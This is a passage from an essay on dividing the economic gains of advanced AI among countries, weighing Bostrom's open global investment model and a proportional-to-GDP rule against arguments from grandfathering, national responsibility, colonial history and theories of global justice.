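or about 0.96. The assumption of equal stakes favours the national project, since Americans would probably not benefit equally from it. Any inequality among them would push the figure higher.

The estimate for share ownership is less certain. If a fraction *q* of the world's people own all the shares, and the Gini coefficient among these owners is *g*, then the coefficient for the whole world is 1 − *q*(1 − *g*). If a fifth of people own shares, the coefficient among them would have to be only 0.55 to give a world figure of 0.91. The American figures imply at least 0.53 among Americans, and it would be that low only if the other 99 per cent all owned equal amounts. With a more plausible 0.8 among owners, the world figure becomes 0.96, the same as for the national project. It would be lower if more people owned shares. The difference Bostrom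 found, 0.04 to 0.06, is therefore small compared with the uncertainty about who owns shares.

Even if the estimate is right, the coefficient reduces a distribution to one number, and other measures rank the two arrangements differently. The table assumes that stakes under open investment are distributed like present wealth or share ownership. Its last row adds a national project that shares 5 per cent of its profits equally among everyone in the world.

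| Arrangement | Gini coefficient | Held by the 1% with the largest stakes | Held by the half with the smallest stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open investment | 0.90–0.92 (estimate) | About half | Very little |
| US project, equal stakes for Americans | 0.96 | 24% | Nothing |
| US project that shares 5% with everyone | 0.91 | 23% | 2.5% |

Open investment has a lower coefficient than the national project, but it gives the top 1 per cent about twice as much. It would include wealthy and moderately wealthy people outside the United States, but poor Americans would lose most of the equal stake they would have had in the national project. The poorest people in poor countries would get almost nothing under either proposal. Whether open investment is fairer therefore depends on whether one cares more about including other countries or about limiting what the richest people receive.

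The last row shows how much the result depends on which alternatives are considered realistic. A national project would need to share only about 4 to 6 per cent of its profits to match the coefficient Bostrom estimates for open investment, and this would help the poorest half more. MacAskill's plan sets aside 10 per cent for countries in good standing. Open investment loses its advantage on this measure if such sharing is realistic, but keeps it if an American government would share nothing.

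Bostrom argues that taxes would increase the advantage of open investment, because governments around the world could tax their citizens' dividends and spend the money on everyone, as some surely would. But he notes that taxes on the company would go mainly to the country where it is incorporated. If the company were American, the United States would collect those taxes before foreign shareholders received anything. He counts this as a reason for other countries to prefer a treaty organisation like Intelsat.

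### What later buyers gain

The right to buy shares is worth much less than the shares. Suppose investors think an AGI company is equally likely to end up worth $10 trillion or nothing. Leaving aside interest and payment for risk, the whole company would sell for about $5 trillion today. A country that bought a tenth of it would pay $500 billion and end up with either $1 trillion or nothing, so on average it would gain nothing. A founder who received a tenth when the company was worth $10 million would also have $1 trillion if it succeeded.

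Most of the expected gains thus go to whoever owned the company before investors came to expect AGI. Later buyers make large profits only if AI turns out to be worth more than the market expected. They may still have good reason to buy shares as insurance. A country whose workers lost their jobs to AGI would receive money just when it needed it. But it would have to buy the shares in advance, and a poor country would struggle to find $500 million, let alone $500 billion.

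Buying shares also might not bring much control, because a company could separate votes from profits. Bostrom describes three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If key parties held 1 per cent of the company's shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the bottom class, the key parties would have about 91 per cent of the votes. The numbers are only an illustration, and Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread.

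Shareholders would not necessarily get the technology either. The US government could forbid the company to sell its best AI abroad, even to countries that owned part of it. A state that wants to preserve its power relative to the United States would have little use for dividends if it could not buy the AI. Bostrom concedes that investment opportunities would not at present persuade America's rivals to give up their own AGI programmes, though he thinks such opportunities might make those programmes less urgent.

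### Published criticisms of Bostrom's model

Some critics doubt that governments would respect the shareholders' rights. In the blog post *AI 132 Part 2 Actively Making It Worse*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that the model depends on the rule of law. He says the US government's recent treatment of the chipmaker Intel shows that it can break norms and take things even in normal times, and asks why anyone would trust a government not to nationalise a company on the verge of AGI. He also quotes the writer Dean Ball, who joked that Bostrom had reinvented capitalism with the rule of law and light regulation.

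Ball's joke has some truth in it, but Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and wants it partly as a reason to resist nationalisation. He proposes making expropriation difficult and unattractive. The company could keep data centres and copies of its models abroad, and its American data centres could shut down unless enough foreign governments regularly sent them a coded approval. Influential investors at home would also lobby against a seizure. These measures might deter a government that wanted money, but they would probably do less to stop one that thought its national survival depended on controlling AGI.

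Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, summarises other criticisms along with Bostrom's replies. One objection is that neither China nor the United States can credibly promise to protect investors. Bostrom replies that this makes the model less likely to happen, not less desirable, and that investors still buy American bonds, so they must trust American financial commitments. But realism is one of his main arguments for the model, so an objection about its likelihood is serious. Demand for bonds is also weak evidence about how a government would treat the owners of something far more powerful than any existing company.

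Critics also complain that the model would not prevent misuse or stop an AI from escaping human control. Bostrom replies that governments could add rules to address most such problems, and that he intends the model for the period before AI far exceeds human abilities. He accepts that it would not suit a pause in AI development or people who want one.

Algon reports that the AI researcher Wei Dai objected to the model because it rewards the leaders and early investors of AGI companies for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom answers that society does not currently tax people for increasing that risk, and that it might be bad to punish them retroactively for acting on the incentives they faced. He prefers moral praise and blame, but would accept higher taxes as long as the rates did not approach 100 per cent.

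His reply is weaker because the model would change existing rules. A government that followed it fully would give up some of its present power to nationalise AGI companies or impose special taxes on them. This would make early owners' fortunes safer than they are today, just as those fortunes might become the largest in history. Someone could oppose taking what these owners have already earned and still see no reason to promise them so much protection in advance.

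## Whether present holdings give a claim to future gains

An early investor in an AI company can point to a stake in what produces the gains. But the proportional rule would also give large shares to rich countries and rich people who own no part of any AI. They might win those shares by bargaining, but a strong bargaining position does not make a division fair. The philosopher John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice".

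Most arguments about existing holdings support keeping them, which the no-loss floor already allows. To support the proportional rule, an argument must also show that a party (in this debate, usually a country) with 60 per cent of the old wealth has a claim to 60 per cent of the new wealth.

Ada, Ben and Cora own houses worth 600, 300 and 100 gold coins. They dig together on common land and find a treasure of 900 coins. If they divide it in proportion to the value of their houses, Ada gets 540 coins, Ben 270 and Cora 90. If they divide it equally, each gets 300. Ada may keep her house either way, so she needs a reason beyond owning it to take six times as many coins as Cora.

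### Caney's criticism of grandfathering

Philosophers have discussed such claims mainly in debates about permits to emit greenhouse gases. Limiting climate change means capping total emissions and deciding how much each country may emit, and a rule based on past emissions gives rich countries the most per person.

The political philosopher Simon Caney describes the grandfathering of emissions permits as having two parts (quoted in Knight 2012, *What is grandfathering?*). A party's fair share depends on its past share, and the party receives its permits free. The proportional rule has the same two parts, with wealth in place of emissions. Caney objects that grandfathering emissions worldwide would stop poor countries from developing enough to meet their citizens' basic needs. He writes that it "seems perverse" (quoted in Knight 2013, *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*).

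Caney also wrote that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, took this as a challenge. The usual defence was that rich countries would not sign a climate agreement without it. Bovens compares accepting grandfathering for that reason to making concessions to the Mafia, which may prevent a bloodbath but nobody calls fair.

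The objection from basic needs is weaker against the proportional rule for AI, because a proportional share of the gains makes a poor country richer, whereas a cap on emissions can hold it back. In the earlier example with three countries, each inhabitant of C would receive 1.5 units on top of their present 0.17, while each inhabitant of A would receive 54. If 1.5 units did not cover basic needs in C, Caney's objection would still apply, because the rule would give A wealth that C needed more.

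### First use

Bovens bases his defence on John Locke's seventeenth-century argument for private property in land. It has four premises:

1. A resource that nobody has yet claimed lies open to everyone.
2. People may take part of it if they leave enough and as good for others, so that nobody is worse off, and if they take no more than they can put to good use.
3. Those who take a part on these terms acquire a claim to go on using it.
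4. When any further taking would harm others, the taking stops, and the earlier users keep their unequal parts.

Bovens applies this to the atmosphere, which can absorb a limited amount of greenhouse gas without harm. He compares it to a lake that hardly anyone used in 1800. People put larger and smaller boats on it until, by 1960, any more would have spoiled it for everyone. The owners then receive licences for the boats they have, and newcomers must buy a licence from an existing owner. Bovens sees very little wrong with this, and most people would probably agree.

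But the licences cover only the boats already on the lake. Suppose a flood creates a second lake next to the first. Bovens's argument gives the owner of the largest boat no greater right to the new lake than anyone else, because she has never used it and it still has room for everyone. The gains from AI are like the second lake, so past use of other resources gives no one a claim to them.

If anyone has a first-use claim to AI, it is the people who build it. Their claim would depend on what they had built, not on their total wealth, so a follower of Locke would rather let AI developers keep the gains than divide them in proportion to GDP. In the treasure case, the three neighbours dug together and have equal claims. If Ada had done most of the digging, she could ask for more coins, but so could Cora if she had done most of it.

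A supporter of the proportional rule might reply that AI grows out of existing wealth, so the owners of that wealth have a claim to the gains, just as an orchard's owner has a claim to next year's fruit. This argument supports counting wealth that contributes to AI, such as chips and power stations, but not a country's vineyards or old paintings, which the proportional rule would also count at full value.

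Bovens also limits the claim to keep what one has. He discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several people own wells and all but one run dry. Nozick thought that the last owner could not charge whatever he liked if he had merely been lucky, but perhaps could if he had looked after his well better than the others. Bovens concludes that the condition of leaving enough for others still applies after someone first takes property, though less strictly. If it applied just as strictly, a village could seize an orchard as soon as it preferred a park. But owners can lose their rights if keeping the property greatly harms others, and good management excuses them only for a while. An heir who spends his days surfing in Malibu cannot appeal to hard work, as the person who saved the well can.

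Bovens is the best-known philosophical defender of grandfathering, but he rejects a permanent proportional rule. He argues that a rule that suits boats does not suit industry. People who can't get a boat licence can take up another hobby or drive to another lake, but countries that could not industrialise would have stayed in dire poverty, with no money to buy permits. If Indian and American emissions per head had stood at 1 to 100 when emissions were still harmless, he says, fixing that ratio for the future would border on "moral madness". He defends permits that start out unequal and gradually converge, with some weight for early investments and some for poverty, waste and past pollution.

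Knight (2012) thinks Bovens still gives too much weight to first use. The right to take unclaimed land seems fair when everyone has it, but people born later find nothing left to take. Their holdings depend on inheritance, for which they deserve no credit. In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017), Rudolf Schuessler also argues that the Lockean defence fails, although he thinks grandfathering can be defended in another way. The objection from latecomers seems right to me as a limit on inherited claims to land or air. It matters less for the proportional rule, which first use doesn't support even for the first generation.

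### Legitimate expectations

People also make plans around what they hold. They take out mortgages, train for careers and buy homes they can reach only by car. If they had good reason to expect the rules to stay the same, and would suffer from a sudden change, new rules should take some account of their plans. This argument can justify protecting holdings even when no one has shown that people acquired them fairly.

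Knight (2013) discusses Wesley and Peterson's observation that people in industrialised countries had built their lives around activities such as driving. They doubted that this could justify keeping emissions so unequal, because cuts in rich countries mostly affect luxuries. Meyer and Sanklecha's *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice* (2011) concluded that people who emit far more than a just share have reasonable grounds to expect to continue, and that this expectation is morally permissible, but only with major qualifications. E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* reports that philosophers have overwhelmingly rejected defences of grandfathering, and that some now use legitimate expectations to decide how to treat losses during a transition.

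The argument is strongest when people stand to lose what they already have. A pensioner who has counted on an income has a good complaint if AI policy takes it away. That complaint supports a guarantee against such losses, or at least compensation for them, but it doesn't entitle the pensioner to a share of wealth that nobody had planned on.

Some plans do include growth. Suppose that countries A, B and C, with 60, 30 and 10 units, plan on growth of 3 per cent a year for 20 years. They expect about 108, 54 and 18 units, or about 180 in total. If AI raises total wealth to 1,000, governments can meet all these expectations and still have about 820 units to divide on some other basis.

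Parties that were counting on much larger gains are a harder case. A shareholder who bet on AI can expect to keep the shares but has no right to win the bet. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man called Louis, who deliberately acquires an expensive taste that leaves him worse off unless he gets more money. Knight (2013) agrees with Dworkin that Louis should get no compensation, using a taste for vintage claret as the example. A government would be in much the same position if it had borrowed heavily against AI gains that nobody had promised it. So would Ada if she had ordered a second house before anyone had dug on the common.

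If governments adopted the proportional rule, countries would borrow and make spending commitments based on the future shares they expected. They could later cite those commitments as a reason to keep the rule, but that is no reason to adopt it in the first place.

### Past use as one reason among several

Knight distinguishes three versions of grandfathering. On the strong version, past use alone determines what a party should receive. On the weak version, it only breaks ties. He defends a moderate version, in which past use is a *pro tanto* reason for a larger share, meaning it always counts but stronger reasons can outweigh it.

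Knight gives past emissions some weight because change can be harmful, not because he thinks emitting carbon earns anyone a right to emit more. In his 2013 paper he imagines two equally rich parties, High and Low, who emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their total to 10. If each gets 5 tonnes, High has to give up half its emissions and Low gives up none. Knight thinks that 6 tonnes for High and 4 for Low would probably do less harm overall. If a third party, Poor, has a stronger claim than either, High's past emissions still make some difference. Perhaps High and Poor should divide their permits 4 to 6, while Low and Poor should divide theirs 3 to 7.

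One objection is that this rewards people for having indulged themselves. Knight answers with the philosopher Garrett Cullity's remark that continuing something can be defensible even when starting it was not, because stopping may now be a greater burden than never starting would have been. A more serious objection is that other reasons may almost always outweigh past use. Knight largely accepts this where basic needs are at stake. He thinks grandfathering matters mainly among rich countries, such as the United States, which emitted 18 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in 2008, and France, which emitted 5.9.

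The argument fails when there is more to share instead of less. If High and Low had 30 tonnes to divide, 15 would be enough for both to carry on as before, without the hardship of adjusting to less. High's past would give it no special claim to the other 15.

Applied to money, Knight's reasoning even favours the poor. He assumes that an extra dollar does more good to someone who has less, which is also true under the logarithmic utility Drexler used. With that utility, one more unit is worth about 13 times as much to an inhabitant of C, who has a sixth of a unit, as to an inhabitant of A, who has six. Knight's reasoning would therefore give Cora extra coins for the same reason that it gives High extra permits.

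Past income could still matter if AI causes losses. An accountant with a large mortgage who loses her job to AI may face a harder adjustment than someone who loses a smaller salary, and moderate grandfathering would give her somewhat more help. This is a reason to link compensation partly to past income, but not to link shares of the gains to it.

### National responsibility

The political philosopher David Miller gives a different reason for respecting inequality between countries in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), arguing that nations can be responsible for the results of their collective decisions. If one nation saves and invests in schools while another does not, the first will probably become richer, and Miller does not consider that difference unjust in itself. Nations that always had to make up for each other's choices would have little control over their own future.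 He also argues for a global minimum, a set of basic human rights that everyone should be able to enjoy.

Many people who live under a national policy had no say in it, including children and the subjects of dictatorships. Some countries also became rich partly through conquest or luck, and national responsibility gives them no claim to wealth gained that way. The argument is therefore most convincing for a democracy whose citizens are living with the results of their own recent decisions.

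Even where national responsibility applies, it does not lead to the proportional rule. Suppose two countries have the same GDP, but one has spent thirty years training engineers and building power stations while the other has spent its money on palaces. If AI gains depend on engineers and electricity, national responsibility favours the first country, but the proportional rule gives both the same share. It would also give less to a poorer country that had trained more engineers than either. A party that bases its claim on the results of good policy should want shares to depend on the policies that contributed to AI.

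Responsibility can also bring burdens. In a lecture on climate change, Miller (2008) looked for principles for deciding what each person or group must do to keep emissions at a safe level. A country that claims credit for its success in AI could likewise be held responsible for harm that its AI does elsewhere.

### Starting from the status quo

The economist James Buchanan (1975) tried to avoid judging whether present holdings are fair. "We start from here, from where we are", he wrote in *The Limits of Liberty*. He argued that any reform has to start from the existing rules because they are the only ones in force. He added that a legitimate change to basic rights needs everyone's agreement, because nobody has a right to impose one. Since people agree only to changes they expect to benefit from, reformers have to offer present holders something, however those holders became rich.

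Buchanan denied that this was a defence of the status quo, and noted that the institutions that survive need not be the best ones. In the book's fifth chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he also described rights as shared expectations about how others will behave, and warned against thinking of them as amounts of goods. Cora and Ada both expect Cora to stay out of Ada's house unless invited, but they don't share an expectation that Ada will get 540 of any 900 coins they find. Similarly, a country may have a right that others leave its factories alone without having a right to a quarter of world output.

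In Buchanan's own example of an agreement, two people gain equally rather than in proportion to what they already hold. They live without any law, and after losses from fighting and guarding their property they have 10 and 2 units. They agree to disarm and end up with 15 and 7, so each gains 5. Dividing the same total gain in proportion would have left them with about 18.3 and 3.7. Buchanan chose the numbers only as an illustration, but they meet all his conditions, so starting from the status quo does not require proportional gains.

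Buchanan's argument doesn't guarantee present holdings either. He supposes that two people hold 15 and 7 units, and that the richer one later comes to believe a return to lawlessness would leave each of them with 6. The richer person may then accept a split of 13 and 9, giving up 2 units to make the rest more secure.

The main difficulty with Buchanan's approach is that it gives a veto to people who benefit from unfair arrangements. In a discussion for Liberty Fund (2013), Peter Boettke asks what follows if a reform is meant to change a status quo that favours one group. On Buchanan's view, reformers have to compensate that group for what it would lose. This may be a reasonable way to avoid force when people already own what they would lose, but with new wealth it could mean compensating them for something they never owned.

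Suppose nobody gets any of the treasure until all three neighbours agree. In a standard model of bargaining by the mathematician John Nash, they choose the division that maximises the product of their gains in utility. With logarithmic utility, Ada gets about 346 coins, Ben 308 and Cora 246. Ada's wealth helps her get the most, because Cora needs the money more and will settle for less, but the result is still much closer to an equal division than to a division by house size. Ada's larger share also reflects only what she could get by holding out, which is the kind of advantage that Rawls said could not make a division just.

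The status quo also includes the property rights of AI companies. Under existing rules, much of the profit from AI would go to their shareholders. Dividing that profit into shares based on GDP instead would be a large change, and on Buchanan's view it would need the shareholders' consent. Someone who insists on starting from the status quo therefore has more reason to defend the present owners of AI than to defend the proportional rule.

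### Judging new wealth together with old

The houses might reduce a neighbour's claim to the treasure rather than increase it. Caney's *Just Emissions* (2012) distinguishes two ways of sharing out a good. The method of isolation divides it without regard to other questions of justice, while the method of integration considers it together with matters such as poverty, trade and health. Caney's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Climate Justice*, calls it "misguided and quixotic" to apply principles of justice to climate change in isolation.

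Caney's view counts against simple equality as well as grandfathering. He favours equality between people overall but rejects equal emission permits for everyone, partly because people's needs differ. For example, some live in colder places, and some depend on electrical medical equipment.

If the neighbours want equality and consider only the treasure, each gets 300 coins, which leaves Ada with property worth 900 coins, Ben with 600 and Cora with 400. If they count the houses as well, they have 1,900 coins' worth to share, or about 633 each. Ada then gets only 33 coins from the treasure, Ben 333 and Cora 533.

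If Ada had saved for years to build her house while Cora spent the same income on holidays, Ada could fairly object to having the house counted against her. Arguments from responsibility and legitimate expectations support that objection. But even if they succeed completely, they only bring her share back to 300 coins, and she would need another argument to raise it to 540.

An earlier agreement could provide such a claim. If the neighbours had bought the common together, each paying in proportion to the size of their house, Ada would own 60 per cent of the land and could claim 60 per cent of what lay under it. Her claim would come from the purchase, and she would have the same claim if she had paid the same amount but owned no house. Countries have not bought shares in AI in proportion to their GDP. MacAskill's international project would let its founders acquire such claims, but in proportion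 to what they invested.

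## The objection that the rule rewards past injustice and luck

Ada's house is worth 600 coins and Cora's is worth 100. Suppose this is partly because Ada's grandfather stole 200 coins from Cora's grandfather and put the money into the house. Without the theft, the houses of Ada, Ben and Cora would be worth 400, 300 and 300 coins, and dividing the 900-coin treasure in proportion to house value would give Ada 360 coins and Cora 270. With the theft, Ada gets 540 and Cora gets 90, so Ada gains another 180 coins from a theft committed two generations ago.

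Critics of the proportional rule can argue that many countries are in Ada's position or Cora's. Their objection has four premises:

1. Present wealth owes much to birthplace, conquest and exclusion.
2. Advantages gained in these ways do not justify further advantages.
3. The proportional rule turns them into larger ones.
4. Fairer divisions of the gains are possible.

If all four are true, the rule is unfair even if every country would accept it. The parties here are countries, but the objection is ultimately about the people who live in them.

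The third premise is mostly arithmetic. If a past wrong moved *t* units of wealth from one country to another, the rule moves a further *t*G / X. When total wealth grows tenfold, G / X is 9, so every stolen unit brings in nine more. Cora gets 180 coins fewer than she would have got without the theft. Someone who measures inequality by ratios could reply that Ada is still six times as rich as Cora, as she was before, but Cora's loss is the same on any measure of inequality.

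### Birthplace

The first premise is easiest to establish for birthplace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, cite figures showing that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Where output per head is below $1,000 a year, hardly anyone can earn the average income of a rich country, however hard they work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, and that this gives everyone a claim to benefit from advanced technology.

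This argument doesn't depend on how some countries became rich, so it would be unaffected if every study of colonialism were wrong. It does depend on the contested moral claim that others have a duty to make up for bad luck, which a person can deny while still regarding bad luck as unfair. A history of conquest would give the objection a second basis.

### Colonial institutions

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, trace the large differences in wealth between former colonies back to disease. Europeans settled in large numbers where they could expect to survive, as in Canada and New Zealand, and set up institutions that protected private property and limited the power of government. Where malaria and yellow fever killed settlers, colonisers were more likely to set up "extractive" institutions, whose main purpose was to send the colony's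 resources home. Belgian rule in the Congo is the standard example. The three economists argue that both kinds of institution outlasted colonial rule.

They could not test this just by comparing institutions with incomes, because rich countries can afford better institutions. They needed an instrument, something that affected institutions but had no other effect on incomes today. They used the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies, mostly from before the twentieth century. Europeans knew about these dangers at the time. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as a place to send convicts because too many would die, and the government sent the convicts to Australia instead.

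Death rates explained more than a quarter of the variation in present institutions, which the study measured by the risk that a government will seize private investments. The study estimated that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually make Nigeria up to seven times as rich, when Chile was actually more than 11 times as rich as Nigeria. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues (2000) estimated that differences in institutions explain about three quarters of the income differences between former colonies.

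In a comment on the study, the economist David Albouy (2012) identified serious problems with its death rates. He reported that only 28 of its 64 countries had rates from within their own borders. The study assigned rates from elsewhere to the other 36. For example, it used figures from French military campaigns in western Mali for countries as far away as Angola and Uganda. Mali's own rate came from a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49 per cent of an expedition in two months. The study multiplied that rate by six to get 2,940 deaths a year per 1,000 soldiers. For 16 Latin American countries, it relied on 19 deaths among bishops and multiplied the bishops' death rates by 4.25 to make them comparable with those of soldiers.

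The study also mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who died of disease much more often. It was more likely to use campaign rates for countries that are now poor and have weak property rights, which favoured its hypothesis. When Albouy adjusted for this and left out the 36 borrowed rates, the link between death rates and institutions virtually disappeared.

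Acemoglu and colleagues replied in the same year that Albouy had discarded almost 60 per cent of the sample, despite plentiful evidence about European deaths in the places he left out, and had classified campaigns inconsistently. The dispute continued after the three won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. A blog post from that October, *Controversy over recently honored claims in the paper*, reported a colleague's view that many economists still have doubts about the data, although the blogger had not examined the study. The sevenfold estimate for Nigeria is therefore too uncertain to rely on. There is good evidence from other history that colonial governments shaped later institutions, but it is still unclear how much of today's income gap this explains.

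### The slave trades

In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nunn (2008) estimated how many people were taken from the territory of each present-day African country. Between 1400 and 1900, traders took about 12 million people from Africa across the Atlantic and about 6 million more across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Shipping records show where people embarked, but many had come from further inland. Nunn therefore also used sale records, court papers and other documents that gave the ethnic origins of more than 80,000 people taken across the Atlantic. For example, if 100,000 people left from a coastal country, and the documents listed four people from that country for every one from the country inland of it, he assigned 80,000 to the coastal country and 20,000 to the inland one.

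The countries that lost the most people for their size are the poorest today. Across 52 countries, the relationship held after Nunn allowed for climate, geography, colonial ruler, religion and natural resources. For illustration only, he treated the correlation as cause and effect to estimate its size. A country with the average income in his data, $1,249 per person in 2000, would have had an income of $1,864, about 50 per cent higher, if its losses had been smaller by one standard deviation, a typical difference between the countries.

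Nunn found that the areas with the densest populations in 1400, a rough sign of prosperity, tended to lose the most people to the slave trades. This is evidence against the explanation that traders simply went to places that were already poor. Traders needed partners with working markets, and in crowded areas they could obtain many captives by provoking wars. Gabon, whose people violently resisted the Portuguese, lost relatively few. Nunn also used each country's distance from the places that bought slaves as an instrument, and again found that the trades reduced later income. This method assumes that distance from those markets affected incomes only through the slave trades, which nobody can fully verify.

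The history suggests how the damage could have lasted. Villages raided one another for captives, and people sold captives to buy weapons to protect themselves. Courts began to punish crimes with enslavement. In 1526 the king of Kongo complained to Portugal that traders were kidnapping even members of his own family, and his once powerful state later collapsed.

Neither study measures how much the colonisers and slave buyers gained, so the evidence that these wrongs made some countries poorer is stronger than the evidence that they made others rich. The objection to the proportional rule depends only on the first claim. If the slave trades cut a country's output by a third, a GDP-based rule would also cut its share of the AI gains by about a third, whether or not anyone else had profited.

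### From old advantages to new ones

Charles Beitz, a political philosopher, argued in 1979 that countries do not deserve the natural resources in their territory. People do not deserve their talents either, but talents are part of who they are. Oil and copper are there for whoever takes them first, so people elsewhere can reasonably ask for a share. Beitz thought countries would agree to redistribute wealth from resources if they had to choose the rules without knowing what lay under their soil.

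Beitz and the philosopher Thomas Pogge also extended John Rawls's theory of justice to the world economy. Rawls's difference principle held that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, Beitz and Pogge saw no good reason to apply this principle only within countries, since international rules on trade and property also affect how well people live. Pogge compared nationality to race and social class, which nobody chooses.

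The proportional rule would have trouble meeting the difference principle. In the example with three countries, it gives each inhabitant of C 1.5 units of the gains, while an equal division gives them 9. A supporter of the rule might say that equal sharing would discourage investment in AI and so leave less to share, but C would do better under the proportional rule only if equal sharing shrank the gains from 900 units to less than 150.

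Pogge later made an argument for people who think they have no duty to help foreigners, only a duty not to harm them. He held that powerful states impose international rules that predictably keep people poor. For example, the rules let whoever seizes control of a country sell its oil to buyers who then legally own it, so a dictator can use the money to pay for an army. If this is harm, rich countries owe the poor much more than charity. Rajczi, in *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice*, credits Pogge with showing that even a minimal view of duties to foreigners might demand a lot. The argument depends on how much poverty these rules cause and whether feasible alternatives would cause less, and economists disagree about both.

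In *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes how slavery and colonialism created a world order in which advantages and disadvantages accumulate over generations. A family or country that starts ahead can invest more, borrow more cheaply and recover faster from a disaster. Táíwò therefore sees reparations as a project to build a fairer order, as well as a debt for past wrongs. On this view, the gains from AI are a further advantage, and sharing them in proportion to present wealth would send most of them to those who gained from earlier advantages.

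Many people in rich countries will answer that they have enslaved and conquered nobody. That is a good reason not to punish them, but punishment is not part of the objection. Ada is innocent of her grandfather's theft and may even have a good case for keeping the house, but neither is a reason to give her more of the treasure because she has the house.

The fourth premise does not require perfect equality. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh defend the more modest claim that everyone is entitled to benefit substantially from advanced technology. They allow people who contribute more to receive more, and reject only exclusive benefit. A proportional division could satisfy them if growth were large and the money reached people who now have almost nothing. But several of their reasons favour giving poor countries more than a proportional share. They point out that AI draws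 on knowledge accumulated worldwide over centuries, as well as on present-day miners and teachers, and very little of this contribution shows up in a poor country's GDP.

Many other ways of dividing the gains would do more for poor countries. Low-income countries have about 20 per cent of the world's people and 4.5 per cent of its output at purchasing power parity. If the gains were $100 trillion, dividing them in proportion to population would give these countries about $12,000 per person, while dividing them in proportion to output would give about $2,700.

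### Whether justice stops at the border

Many philosophers think that Beitz and Pogge ask too much. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that justice in the distribution of wealth applies only within a state. A state forces its citizens to obey laws that it makes in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. No world government makes and enforces laws in everyone's name. Nagel accepts a humanitarian duty to save foreigners from starvation and violence, but he doesn't think it is unjust for one country to be richer than another.

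Rawls himself took a similar view in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought that well-governed countries must help "burdened" societies, which are too poor or too weak to build decent institutions. This duty of assistance ends once every society can govern itself decently and protect basic rights, however much richer some countries remain. Rawls believed that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. Like David Miller, he also thought that countries should not have to make up for each other's choices.

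If Nagel or Rawls is right, critics cannot call a division of the AI gains unjust simply because it leaves Norway far richer than Malawi. But neither gives a reason to prefer the proportional rule. Under his duty of assistance, Rawls would first help countries with failing institutions, regardless of their GDP. Beyond that duty's cut-off, he would permit a proportional division, but also an equal one if countries agreed to it.

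The evidence on colonialism also weakens part of Rawls's case. Acemoglu and colleagues agree with him that institutions largely determine wealth, but they trace many of those institutions to foreign rulers. If they are right, a country may be poor because of institutions that its people did not choose.

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel answered Nagel in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?"), arguing that international bodies already make rules that countries cannot realistically refuse. A country can leave the World Trade Organization, for example, but only by giving up access to markets it needs. An AI agreement could be just as hard to refuse, because under MacAskill's plan members would exclude uncooperative countries from AI-related trade. If an organisation with that much power divided trillions of dollars among the world's countries, it would be hard to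 argue that principles of justice did not apply to the division.

### Whether time has overtaken old wrongs

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that a change in circumstances can make an unjust situation just. In his best-known example, several groups on a savanna each have their own waterhole. One group starts using a second group's waterhole without permission, which is unjust as long as its own has water. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the second group's. The second group would now have to share with the first anyway, so the first group's use of the waterhole has become just.

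In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron explains that he developed this idea to think about the land that European settlers took in countries such as Australia and Canada. Millions of people who had no part in taking it now live there, with needs of their own and nowhere else to go. Trying to undo the past could create new injustices. It is also hard to say who would own what today if history had gone differently, because the answer depends on choices that people never had to make.

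These are strong reasons not to reverse history, but they don't justify dividing new wealth according to the results of that history. In Waldron's example, the drought replaces exclusive ownership with sharing, but it doesn't entitle the intruders to more water because they once trespassed. If justice should respond to present needs and resources, it should also respond to a huge increase in wealth, and poor countries can base their claims on their needs today. Critics can therefore accept Waldron's idea and still reject the proportional rule.

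It is also unclear how many old wrongs the supersession thesis covers. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron has shown only that such changes are possible in limited circumstances, which may not include the colonisation of Australia. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) argues, against the thesis, that redress is possible.

### Whether ratios matter once everyone is rich

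Perhaps the real problem is poverty, not inequality. About one person in ten now lives on less than $3 a day. If world output grew a thousandfold and everyone's income kept pace, someone who now lives on $3 a day would have more than $1 million a year. Hunger and preventable disease could end. It would then seem odd to complain that someone else had $1 billion a year, especially if nobody had become poorer to pay for it.

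Much of what makes global inequality so disturbing would disappear in such a world. The reply is weaker if growth is smaller. With tenfold growth, the same person would have about $11,000 a year, which would end extreme poverty but leave them poor by the standards of rich countries today. And even with thousandfold growth, relative wealth would affect who could buy scarce land or influence governments. Rawls didn't object to inequality between countries as such, but he did object when it kept poor countries from negotiating as equals. A large enough gap might also become permanent.

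As with Drexler's argument from abundance, if extra shares matter so little, rich countries could also accept smaller ones.

### What poor countries could expect without an agreement

The most practical reply is that poor countries may do far better with a proportional share than without one. If an agreement does not change the total gains, a country benefits from the proportional rule when AI would otherwise raise its wealth by a smaller percentage than the world's. A country that expected a larger percentage increase would lose.

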